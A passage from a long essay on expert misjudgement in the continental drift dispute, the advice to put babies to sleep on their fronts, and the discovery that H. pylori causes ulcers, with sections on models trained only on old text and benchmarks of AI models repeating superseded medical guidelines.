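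The decisive evidence came from the sea floor. Echo sounders showed that the mid-ocean ridges form a single system about 60,000 km long, and oceanographers found no sediment older than the middle of the Cretaceous. In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at the ridges and moves away on both sides, a process Robert Dietz named sea-floor spreading. Jeffreys's strongest objection no longer applied, because continents move with this material instead of ploughing through it.

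In 1961 Arthur Raff and Ronald Mason published a magnetic map of the Pacific floor off North America, which showed long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism that they could not explain. Morley saw that sea-floor spreading would produce the stripes if the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reversed, as some researchers already believed. Rock forming at a ridge would record the field's direction at the time and then move away, and after a reversal the next strip would record the opposite direction. He estimated that a pair of stripes was about 35 km wide and took about a million years to form, which gave a speed of 3.5 cm a year, within the modern range of 3 to 10 cm.

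Morley sent this to *Nature* in February 1963, which replied two months later that it had no room. He then tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which rejected the paper in late August with a note from a referee who thought the idea more suitable for discussion "over martinis". An earlier account, *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (Morley, 1986), gives the phrase as "at a cocktail party", so the exact wording is doubtful, but both versions are dismissive. On 7 September *Nature* published the same explanation by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge. The rejections deprived Morley of the credit but delayed geology by only a few months.

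Vine later told Morley that his own paper was not well received at first either. But it contained a prediction that the stripes should be symmetrical about a ridge. In April 1966, Walter Pitman's group presented Eltanin-19, a strikingly symmetrical magnetic profile across a Pacific ridge. Another prediction concerned the faults that join offset sections of a ridge. If new seafloor was spreading from both sections, the faults should slip in the opposite direction to the one the offset suggests. In November, Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to show that they do.

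Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* shows that by April 1967 geologists were divided between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who wanted more before calling drift proven. Within about a year, researchers had combined drift and sea-floor spreading into plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving rigid plates. Jeffreys was still publishing objections in 1970.

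### Dogmatism or reasonable standards

Some accounts attribute the rejection of continental drift to closed minds. Newman's *American Intransigence* blames "a few mandarins" who ignored foreign opinion, and Krill argues that leading textbooks kept teaching students that continents were fixed. The popular claim that geologists attacked Wegener as an outsider, which NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* repeats, is probably overstated. *Plate tectonics* points out that *Nature* gave him a full-page obituary, and that by the late 1920s scientists associated drift as much with Joly and Holmes, who were respected geologists, as with Wegener.

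In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) asks why American scientists called drift "unscientific" while Europeans were receptive. She argues that the Americans were applying standards of method and prior commitments that had served them well.

Under the "method of multiple working hypotheses", geologists were supposed to consider several explanations and weigh the observations for each. Wegener seemed to start with a theory and collect support for it. The American seismologist Harry Fielding Reid complained in 1922 that people had often tried to deduce the Earth's features from a hypothesis and had always failed. Reid was sensible to judge by track record, since most grand theories of the Earth had been wrong. Yet many of the same geologists later accepted Willis and Schuchert's land strips on very little evidence.

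Geologists also rejected drift because it conflicted with a particular model of isostasy. Floating mountains can balance either because their rock is lighter than the rock around them, as John Pratt proposed, or because their crust is thicker, as George Airy proposed. American surveyors assumed Pratt's model and used it to predict gravity across the United States with great precision. Drift would squeeze and thicken the crust, contrary to Pratt's model. Geologists came to treat that model as a finding, although the surveyors had assumed it for convenience and their success supported isostasy in general much more than it supported Pratt over Airy.

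American geologists also relied on interpreting the past through processes visible today. Under drift, a continent at a tropical latitude might not have had tropical animals, because a different arrangement of land and sea could change the climate. I find this the least persuasive of the three reasons for rejecting drift, because drift is itself a slow process that continues today. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* discusses the work of the philosopher Michael Ruse, who argues that plate tectonics is consistent with interpreting the past through present processes.

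Oreskes's account explains why competent people resisted Wegener in 1926. It does less to excuse ignoring du Toit in 1937, or paying so little attention to the two magnetic paths in the late 1950s. The experts' mistake was mostly overconfidence, since a careful reader in 1930 should probably have thought drift a serious possibility whose cause was still unexplained.

Pellegrini goes further and argues that evidence had less to do with geologists' change of mind than people suppose. In Nitecki's survey, geologists who had recently accepted drift knew as little of the new literature as drift's fiercest opponents did. But those who knew the literature best had all accepted drift before 1970. It looks to me as if the evidence persuaded the geologists who read it, and the others deferred to them.

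### What a model trained on the old literature would say

A current AI assistant's answers about continental drift show only what geologists think now. To test whether a large language model could have judged the dispute better than the experts did, researchers need a model trained only on text from that time or earlier. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove the influence of later training data. Several groups have therefore trained models only on old text.

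One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released in April. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. To see how well it anticipates the future, they gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured its surprise:

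surprise = −log₂ *P* / (length of the text in bytes)

*P* is the probability the model assigns to the text. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is better evidence that the cutoff works than that the model has foresight. But later events might be more surprising only because their descriptions use newer words, so the test needs a modern model for comparison. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff. TypewriterLM's surprise rose after the cutoff, while the modern model's stayed fairly flat.

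Levine and colleagues also suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They report no results for these. They tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one, talkie changed a plus to a minus in a program that encodes messages by shifting their letters, so that it decoded them instead.

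In conversation, talkie mostly repeats the outlook of its sources. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely, while warning of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. It also predicted that in 2026 steamships would travel between London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the prediction seems to reflect older books more than recent news.

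Some later knowledge also leaked in, because libraries misdate documents and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern Claude models helped train it to converse, which added more modern influence. A test on drift would be very sensitive to leaks, because a single modern preface to an old geology book could reveal the answer.

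Nobody appears to have published such a test on drift. The evaluations of talkie and TypewriterLM cover events, general knowledge, language and programming, but not scientific disputes that experts got wrong. I suspect talkie would call Wegener's hypothesis ingenious and say that most authorities reject it because no known force is strong enough to move continents. Its training text is almost all English and predates Holmes's 1931 paper and du Toit's 1937 book, and English-language textbooks of the period mostly taught that continents were fixed. If so, it would be repeating an error from its training text.

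A good test would also include theories that geologists were right to reject, such as Reid's examples of a "pentagonal system" and a "tetrahedral system" for the Earth's features. A model that favoured both drift and a tetrahedral Earth would not have shown good judgement. Researchers could use Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, to see whether the answer changed as new evidence entered the training text. A failure would be hard to interpret, because these models are still weak. On an easy set of school science questions, Luo and colleagues found that talkie's base model got 56% right, compared with 77% for a modern model less than a third its size.

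Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Talkie is unsuitable for this test because its sources run to 1930 and would include discussions of the theory. TypewriterLM's cutoff is closer to 1911, but more than 99% of its training text is books and only 0.13% is scientific papers from the Royal Society.

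A model in 1930 could have got drift right by weighing published arguments better than most geologists did, without inventing a theory, as Hassabis's test would require. Weighing arguments well matters more than inventing theories to someone asking an assistant which experts to believe, but it is also harder to verify at the time. AI systems have gone beyond expert opinion in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, but a geologist in 1930 would have had no comparable way to check a model's verdict on Wegener.

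## Advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts

From the mid-1950s until 1988, many childcare manuals told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Babies who sleep this way are several times as likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death). A death is classed as SIDS when a baby under one year old dies, usually during sleep, and an autopsy and investigation find no cause. The early evidence on sleeping position was much simpler to judge than the evidence on continental drift in 1930, when geologists had to weigh fossils against physics. It came from two studies that had counted the same thing, and anybody with the figures could have combined them in an afternoon. Nobody published an overview of such studies until 1988.

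### How the advice spread

In the early twentieth century people often blamed these deaths on mothers, particularly drunken ones, rolling onto their babies. By the 1940s pathologists were doing more autopsies and realised that this was rare. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, reported that most infants thought to have suffocated had been lying face down, although babies did not usually sleep that way at the time. The share was 68%, according to The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), a research summary from a British cot death charity. A health campaign then told parents to avoid the position.

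The campaign was short-lived. In 1945 the paediatrician Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when the covering was a rubber sheet. Woolley also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. Like Jeffreys's calculation about drift, the experiment counted against one proposed cause but did not explain the original observation.

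In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) examined the advice in 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in the UK between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, the texts favoured the back or side, except for one in 1943. Advice then shifted towards the front. For example, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock's bestseller, *Baby and Child Care*, recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956.

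Spock wrote that it was "preferable to accustom a baby to sleeping on his stomach from the start", in a passage quoted in Testing Treatments' *Advice on babies’ sleeping position*. He argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited, and that it tended to keep its head turned the same way, which could flatten one side. Many other authors repeated these arguments, and some added that front sleeping reduced wind or made breathing easier.

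Spock was right that sleeping on the back can flatten a baby's head. *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns on sudden infant death* (Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar, 2022) found that it may nearly triple the odds of a flattened skull. But Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that it makes babies inhale vomit, and the risk of choking was the reason for his advice that would have frightened parents.

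Everyday experience would have seemed to support the advice. Babies sleep longer on their fronts, probably because the position makes them harder to rouse. A tired parent would take the longer sleep as a good sign, though being harder to rouse may be part of the danger. Deaths were too rare for anyone to recognize the danger from their own experience. At two deaths per 1,000 births, a doctor with 100 new babies a year would see about one every five years.

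Hospitals helped to spread the practice. *Suffocated prone* (Högberg and Bergström, 2000), a history of the Swedish case, describes how health care routines meant for patients became advice for the whole population.

But the manuals never fully agreed. One author wrote in 1953 that front sleeping should never be allowed because of the danger of suffocation, and another in 1966 dismissed it as "an American fashion". Many texts continued to recommend side sleeping. A parent who compared several books in the 1960s would have found open disagreement, with very little data to support either position.

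### What the studies showed by 1970

Gilbert and colleagues found no randomised trials of sleeping position and SIDS. Nearly all the evidence came from case-control studies, in which researchers compare babies who died with living babies from the same community. The usual measure is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (front ÷ back among babies who died) / (front ÷ back among living babies)

The first such study, by Carpenter and Shaddick in London, appeared in 1965. Of 107 babies who had died, 25% lay on their fronts and 20% on their backs. Of 183 living babies, 11% slept on their fronts and 45% on their backs. The odds ratio is (25/20)/(11/45), or about 5.1. Because SIDS is rare, this means that babies who slept on their fronts had roughly five times the risk of those who slept on their backs.

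One small study can easily mislead, so researchers pool several in a meta-analysis. They take the logarithm *y* of each study's odds ratio and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies:

pooled *y* = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*, where *w* = 1/(*v* + τ²)

Here *v* is the variance due to chance within a study, which shrinks as the study gets larger, and τ² is the variance in the true effect between studies. The 95% confidence interval is the pooled *y* ± 1.96/√Σ*w*, converted back from logarithms.

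A cumulative meta-analysis adds studies in order of publication and repeats this calculation after each one. Each estimate shows what somebody who had combined all the studies published by that date would have known. Gilbert and colleagues did this for 40 studies, 24 of which recorded the back and side positions separately.

The second study, by Froggatt in Northern Ireland, appeared in 1970. Pooling it with the first gave a statistically significant odds ratio of 2.93 for front against back sleeping (confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). When Gilbert and colleagues compared the front with all other positions together, the association did not become significant until 1986, when five studies gave an odds ratio of 3.00 (1.69 to 5.31). Grouping side sleepers with back sleepers had reduced the contrast, because sleeping on the side also carries some risk.

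The 1970 evidence was weaker than "statistically significant" suggests. Carpenter's figures on sleeping position first appeared in 1972, only as a histogram, so Gilbert and colleagues had to get the numbers from Carpenter. Few babies in either country slept on their fronts. In Northern Ireland, 7% of the 139 babies who died (about ten) and 4% of the 143 living babies (about six) did so. The London comparison also mixed two kinds of record, since coroners noted how dead babies were found and health visitors noted how living babies slept. Froggatt doubted the Northern Irish result because it was significant only for the babies' usual position and not for the position in which they were found.

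The figure of 2.93 also doesn't match the percentages that Gilbert and colleagues print for the two studies. Those percentages imply odds ratios of about 5.1 and 5.6, and any weighted average of the two must fall between them. Either the calculation used different figures or the table contains an error. If the printed percentages are correct, the early case against front sleeping was stronger.

The case for front sleeping was an untested theory about vomit, so there was little to lose by changing the advice. In 1972, a reasonable suspicion of harm should have been enough to stop recommending the position and start a larger study, even though a cautious reader could still have called the link unproven. The London study had also connected SIDS with soft pillows, early bottle-feeding and respiratory symptoms, and when researchers test many factors, some will look important by chance.

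Instead, no comparative study of sleeping position appeared for 16 years. Several teams had data but did not publish them at the time. A British study of deaths from 1976 to 1979 came out in 1988, and an American one from 1978 and 1979 came out in 1992. Another American researcher, Bergman, found that 85% of SIDS victims in a large study had been on their fronts. He claimed that this was normal for the community but gave no figures for living babies.

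The advice itself made the harm harder to detect. Families that follow health advice tend to be at lower risk for other reasons, such as income. While manuals favoured front sleeping, the babies who still slept on their backs came disproportionately from high-risk families, which made back sleeping look less safe than it was. After the advice changed, the bias reversed. The pooled odds ratio for front against back sleeping was 2.95 in studies published before their populations had heard the new advice and 6.91 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect. They acknowledge that bereaved parents may also have misreported a position they had come to see as dangerous. Either bias could have hidden a smaller real risk.

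### Deaths before and after the campaigns

Research in the Netherlands and New Zealand, followed by a 1990 study by Peter Fleming's group in Avon, England, finally persuaded health authorities to change their advice. Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign at the end of 1991, and Sweden changed its advice between 1992 and 1994. The American Academy of Pediatrics changed its advice in 1992, but the United States had no publicity campaign until 1994, according to *The Politics of Cot Death*, from the British maternity charity AIMS.

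Cot deaths fell quickly. Britain had 912 in 1991 and 456 in 1992, according to Hiley and Morley's *Evaluation of government's campaign to reduce risk of cot death* (1994). A US government chart, *SIDS Rate and Sleep Position, 1988-2003*, shows the share of American babies sleeping on their backs rising from 13% in 1992 to 73% in 2003, while the SIDS rate fell from 1.2 to 0.49 per 1,000 births. Högberg and Bergström, in *Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd*, report 30 to 40 deaths a year in Sweden before numbers rose in the 1970s, about 125 in the early 1990s, and less than half that after the advice changed. The Lullaby Trust's *SIDS and SUDC Facts and Figures* (2025) gives 164 unexplained infant deaths in England and Wales in 2023, or 0.28 per 1,000 births.

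Gilbert and colleagues used the fall to estimate how many deaths the delay caused. They assumed that without the harmful advice, the SIDS rate in England and Wales after the first month of life would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births from 1974 to 1991, as it was in the year after the campaign. On that assumption, there were 11,000 excess deaths over the period, or nearly twelve a week. They conclude that a systematic review starting in 1970 "might have prevented" over 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in the USA, Australasia and the rest of Europe.

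They rightly call the British estimate crude, because it attributes the whole fall to sleeping position, although the campaign also warned parents about smoking and overheating. Hiley and Morley complained that there was little evidence that childcare had changed at all. Dwyer and Ponsonby (1996), in *Sudden infant death syndrome*, also date a fall of two thirds in England and Wales to 1989–1993, so part of it came before the campaign. Sleeping position may still explain the early part of the fall, since The Lullaby Trust says word of Fleming's results was already spreading in 1989.

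Changes in how doctors classify deaths also distort the counts. In the United States, the SIDS rate fell by 71% between 1990 and 2015, but the rate of all sudden unexpected infant deaths fell by only 40%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Differences in sudden unexpected infant death rates reported between states*. Officials had begun to record many of these deaths as suffocation or unknown cause instead of SIDS. *National and State Trends in Sudden Unexpected Infant Death* (2018) dates that shift to 1999–2001, too late to explain the sharp fall earlier in the 1990s.

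The figure of 11,000 is better read as a rough death toll for the advice than as the number of babies a review would have saved. A review in the early 1970s would have saved babies only if doctors had noticed it, believed it and persuaded parents. Even the 1991 campaign took time to work. The University of Cambridge describes a study in which SIDS rates became low and stable by 1993 in the least deprived areas but took more than a decade to do so in the most deprived.

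The evidence is still weak by formal standards. Priyadarshi and colleagues pooled 26 studies and found that back sleeping roughly halves the odds of SIDS compared with front or side sleeping, but they rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low. SIDS rates fell rapidly in several countries after the advice changed, which is more convincing than that rating suggests. Gilbert and colleagues consider these falls the strongest evidence that front sleeping is harmful.

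In this case the experts failed mainly by not bringing the evidence together. The early studies appeared in separate journals, and the researchers treated sleeping position as one risk factor among many without systematically reviewing what others had found. Meanwhile, the writers of manuals copied one another. However many books repeat Spock's point about vomit, they contain one argument, and the formula for correlated sources counts them as about one source. If a language model had been trained on the text of 1975, its training data would have contained that argument in many books and Froggatt's figures in very few places.

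### Whether AI models keep superseded advice

Medical advice changes often enough for researchers to test this on today's models. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used reviews from Cochrane, which pools medical studies and updates its conclusions as new studies appear, to find 512 questions whose answers changed in a later review. In 2011, for example, Cochrane's reviewers thought the evidence too weak to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. Eight models had to answer from memory whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time.

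Those rates are less worrying than they sound. A model picking at random among the three possible answers would give the outdated one a third of the time, so most of these models may have given it by chance. The most common outdated answer was also "not enough information", which is seldom dangerous. Vladika and colleagues have better evidence of outdated knowledge in the models' explanations, which often cited decade-old reviews. They also searched the training text of one model, OLMo 2, and found that older reviews appeared more often than newer ones.

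Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed a test that distinguishes outdated knowledge from ignorance. Their TempoMed-Bench has 721 questions based on successive guidelines from the same medical body. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible answers found in neither guideline, and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the superseded advice 15%, and the two other wrong answers only 3% combined. A model that was guessing would have picked those two more often than the superseded advice, so GPT-5 probably made many of its mistakes by repeating guidelines that no longer apply.

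Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidance has had less time to accumulate mentions in the training text. If so, a model may learn a guideline published a year before the cutoff poorly, even though the guideline is in its training text. The advice on infant sleep changed more than thirty years ago amid national publicity, so it should be one of the easier reversals for a model to learn.

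Models were much worse at recalling what advice applied in the past. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, they were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. Guan and colleagues also asked whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year in under 4% of cases. This matters little to a patient who wants today's advice, but more to a doctor trying to understand a treatment decision from 2012.

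### What search and prompting repair

The obvious remedy is to give the model the new guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the most favourable version of this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current recommendation. Another model judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and applied the full revision.

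| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the best) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a small model) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

An incomplete answer can still be clinically correct, for example if it names the right drug but leaves out a minor condition. But GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically wrong on 8.4% of revisions even when it was given the new evidence. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample that overrepresented certain kinds of revision. They judged that 144 did not fully apply the change, and 61 of those were clinically incorrect.

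Replaced advice seems to be harder for models to handle than new advice. A model only has to report a new recommendation, but to replace one it has to work out which parts of the old advice still hold and drop the rest, even though the old wording is in the prompt and probably in the training text too. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully applied only 41.1%, whereas it fully applied 72.0% of removals. Its answers contained outdated content in 10.7% of cases where a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and in 3.0% of cases where a guideline had added one.

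The evidence for that explanation is limited. Only 73 of the revisions were replacements, and the difference in how often replacements and additions were fully applied was no longer significant after Zeng and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Additions also leave less old advice to repeat. Longer recommendations were harder to apply in full, so part of the problem is omission.

When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority, the model repeated less old advice but still left out parts of the new. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully applied the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be chance.

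In practice an assistant also has to find the right guideline. Vladika and colleagues gave five models the first abstract returned by PubMed, a database of medical papers. This raised their scores by 3 to 16 points out of 100, though none got above 43. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with each of two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current advice by 5.6 points and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failure they examined, the search returned the correct guideline along with documents that conflicted with it, and the model gave the wrong answer.

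Developers can instead change the model. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, retrained Qwen3-4B on revised cancer guidelines. The best method used groups of similar cases that shared one list of possible answers, so the model had to tell current advice from close alternatives. Accuracy at judging how far a cancer had spread rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, and the score on a general test of clinical conversations rose slightly. Retrieval raised accuracy only to about 60% and lowered the general score. Methods that edit particular facts in the model's parameters lowered the general score even more.

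Huang and colleagues also ran an older test, MedGUIDE, whose answers on one common type of lung cancer follow guidelines that have since changed. The retrained model's score on that test fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that teaching the model current medicine had made it worse.

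## The discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. A bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most of them, but for most of the twentieth century doctors blamed acid and stress. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, the two Australians who discovered the bacterium's role, won a Nobel Prize in 2005. People whose own theories have met with disbelief like to cite Marshall. The dates fit poorly with the popular story that the medical establishment laughed at him until he drank a beaker of bacteria and proved it wrong. This is partly because ulcer specialists had good trials behind the treatment they recommended, unlike the people who told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

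### Why acid looked like the cause

Early in the 20th century, doctors treated ulcers with bed rest and bland food, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994). They then came to suspect acid as the main cause. "No acid, no ulcer" was a medical slogan from 1910, and in the 1940s the surgeon Dragstedt began treating ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. The operation worked, and so did the acid-blocking drugs of the 1970s. The doctor Kimball Atwood points out in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* that reducing acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% on a placebo.

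Stress seemed a plausible cause of ulcers because animals under stress secrete more acid. Ulcers had also surged among soldiers in the Second World War, and British doctors called them "war ulcers".

But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, and nobody knew why some people made too much acid. If an ulcer needs both acid and another factor, removing the acid will heal it, whatever that factor is. The drug trials were therefore strong evidence that the drugs healed ulcers, but much weaker evidence about what caused them.

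Bacteria had been a rival explanation for ulcers since 1875. Many accounts say the American gastroenterologist Palmer ended support for it in 1954 by examining the stomachs of 1,180 people and finding no bacteria. But he had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly, and a 1940 paper he cited had recommended a silver stain instead.

Palmer probably gets too much of the blame. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only listed them. The word "acid" appeared in 145. The search terms would have missed a paper that mentioned only "infection" or "streptococci", and French or German doctors may have thought differently, but a few missed papers would not close so wide a gap. Earlier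 researchers had damaged the bacterial theory by blaming the wrong microbes. One of them, Rosenow, thought streptococci spread to the stomach from the mouth and throat, and advised surgeons to remove the source of infection. Others could not reproduce his results.

### From Warren's microscope to the treatment trials

*Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) follows the discovery from 1979, when Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed spiral bacteria in a biopsy from a man with gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining. Warren asked for a silver stain, which made the bacteria much easier to see, and he kept finding them for two years. Marshall, a trainee with six months to spend in gastroenterology, joined him in 1981.

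Marshall and Warren could not grow the bacteria at first. Laboratory staff threw the plates away after 48 hours, as they did with ordinary bacterial cultures, and more than thirty attempts failed. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, a plate sat in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients. All 13 who had duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium. In January 1983 Marshall submitted the result to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's meeting, which accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his. *The Lancet* printed letters from both men that year and the full study in 1984. In the study, they wrote that the bacteria "may be an important factor" in causing ulcers, but conceded that a study of this kind could not prove it, because bacteria might simply settle in a stomach that is already damaged.

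The traditional way to rule that out, which comes from the German bacteriologist Robert Koch, is to consistently find the microbe in cases of the disease, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease with the culture. Marshall tried this in pigs without success. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, he had an assistant scrape two dishes of bacteria into beef broth, and then he drank it. After a week he was vomiting, and a biopsy showed gastritis, which Thagard says cleared up on its own. Marshall never developed an ulcer, so the most famous experiment in the story showed that the bacterium causes gastritis but not whether it causes ulcers.

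In 1985 and 1986 Marshall, Warren and others tested whether eliminating the bacterium kept ulcers from returning. They gave 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers either an acid blocker or bismuth (a metal compound that also harms bacteria), together with either an antibiotic or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacterium and 21% of those who had lost it. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only the treatments were randomized, so the patients who lost the infection might have differed from the others in other ways. For example, they might have taken their pills more faithfully and done better partly for other reasons.

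A Houston group then found that ulcers returned in 95% of patients whose ulcers had healed on an acid blocker alone. Critics objected that bismuth might protect the stomach lining directly. It also blackens the stools, so patients could guess what they were taking. In 1993 an Austrian team ran a trial without bismuth. Ulcers came back in about 85% of patients given only the acid blocker and in fewer than 10% of those who also got two antibiotics.

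The old theory was still partly right. In a 1995 Dutch trial, bismuth and antibiotics alone cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid blocker raised the cure rate to 98%.

In February 1994, the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, convened a panel that recommended antimicrobial drugs for every ulcer patient with the infection. The panel was more cautious about cause, calling a causal link to ulcers "more difficult to establish" than the link to gastritis, since most infected people never get an ulcer and researchers had no animal in which to reproduce one. The panel did not need to settle the mechanism to recommend treatment, because clearing the infection cut the rate at which ulcers returned to under 10% in a year.

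### How well the story of the suppressed genius fits

Ten years passed between the *Lancet* study and the panel, but the trials that should have changed a careful doctor's mind came out between 1988 and 1993, so the experts took between one and six years to accept that evidence. By comparison, most American geologists took about fifty years to accept continental drift after Wegener first argued for it.

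Some specialists were scornful. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease researcher, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought, "This guy is a madman." David Forman, a cancer researcher, thought the idea was crazy but worth disproving. Blaser became a leading researcher on the bacterium, and Forman's work convinced him that it causes stomach cancer as well as ulcers. Bacteriologists accepted the new species almost at once because they could grow it themselves.

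Marshall's manner did not help his case. Walter Peterson, a sceptic at the time, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". The Austrian trial is better evidence because Peterson had raised the objection about bismuth.

Atwood argues that the discovery happened as soon as it could have. Doctors needed a safe way to take samples from living stomachs, and flexible endoscopes made this common only in the late 1970s. Bacteriologists also had to learn how to grow organisms that need very little oxygen. The argument seems right about identifying the bacterium, but Atwood also tells the story of a man whose case makes it less convincing about treatment.

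John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, began treating ulcers in 1958 with a pill containing three antimicrobial drugs and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which professors would treat 50 patients with his pill and 50 in the usual way. The authorities refused, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980.

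Lykoudis fits the legend much better than Marshall does, yet nobody could have told from his evidence that he was right. He relied on testimonials, could not name the microbe, and said the pill worked for colitis too. Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who relied on testimonials and selected cases to support an unorthodox regimen and also pleaded for a fair trial. Atwood defends the demand that Lykoudis identify the bacterium before treating it, since antibiotics have side effects, but thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly. The refusal to run the trial is hard to excuse, because 100 patients would have been plenty to detect differences as large as those the Austrians later found.

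The popular story is also partly right about how slowly treatment changed after the experts agreed. A CDC timeline reports that in 1995 about 75% of American ulcer patients were still being treated mainly with acid-reducing drugs and only 5% received antibiotics. Aspirin and similar drugs caused some ulcers, but far fewer than 95% of them. The Communication Initiative cites surveys from 1994 and 1996 in which primary care doctors gave acid drugs to about half of patients with first-time ulcer symptoms without testing for the bacterium. Patients were further behind, with only 27% of the public aware of the link with infection (CDC, 1997). For several years after 1994, a patient who read the official recommendation could have known more about the right treatment than their own doctor did.

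### When sharing everything leads a community astray

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to introduce a model in which every researcher behaves sensibly and the group still settles on the worse treatment.

Each researcher chooses between two treatments with fixed but unknown success rates. They hold a belief about each one, summed up by two numbers, α and β, which act like successes and failures already seen. Each round, they apply whichever treatment they currently think better 1,000 times. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate for that treatment becomes

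estimate = (α + *s*) / (α + β + *n*)

They also update on the results of every colleague they are connected to. The starting values are random numbers between 0 and 4, so early beliefs are weak and varied.

Suppose antibiotics really work 80% of the time and acid drugs 75%. A researcher starts with α = 1 and β = 3 for antibiotics, which gives an estimate of 25%, and α = 3 and β = 1 for acid drugs, which gives 75%. They try acid drugs 1,000 times, succeed 750 times, and still estimate 75%. Working alone, they will probably never try antibiotics. If a colleague tries antibiotics 1,000 times and reports 800 successes, the researcher's estimate for antibiotics rises to 801/1,004, or about 80%, and they switch.

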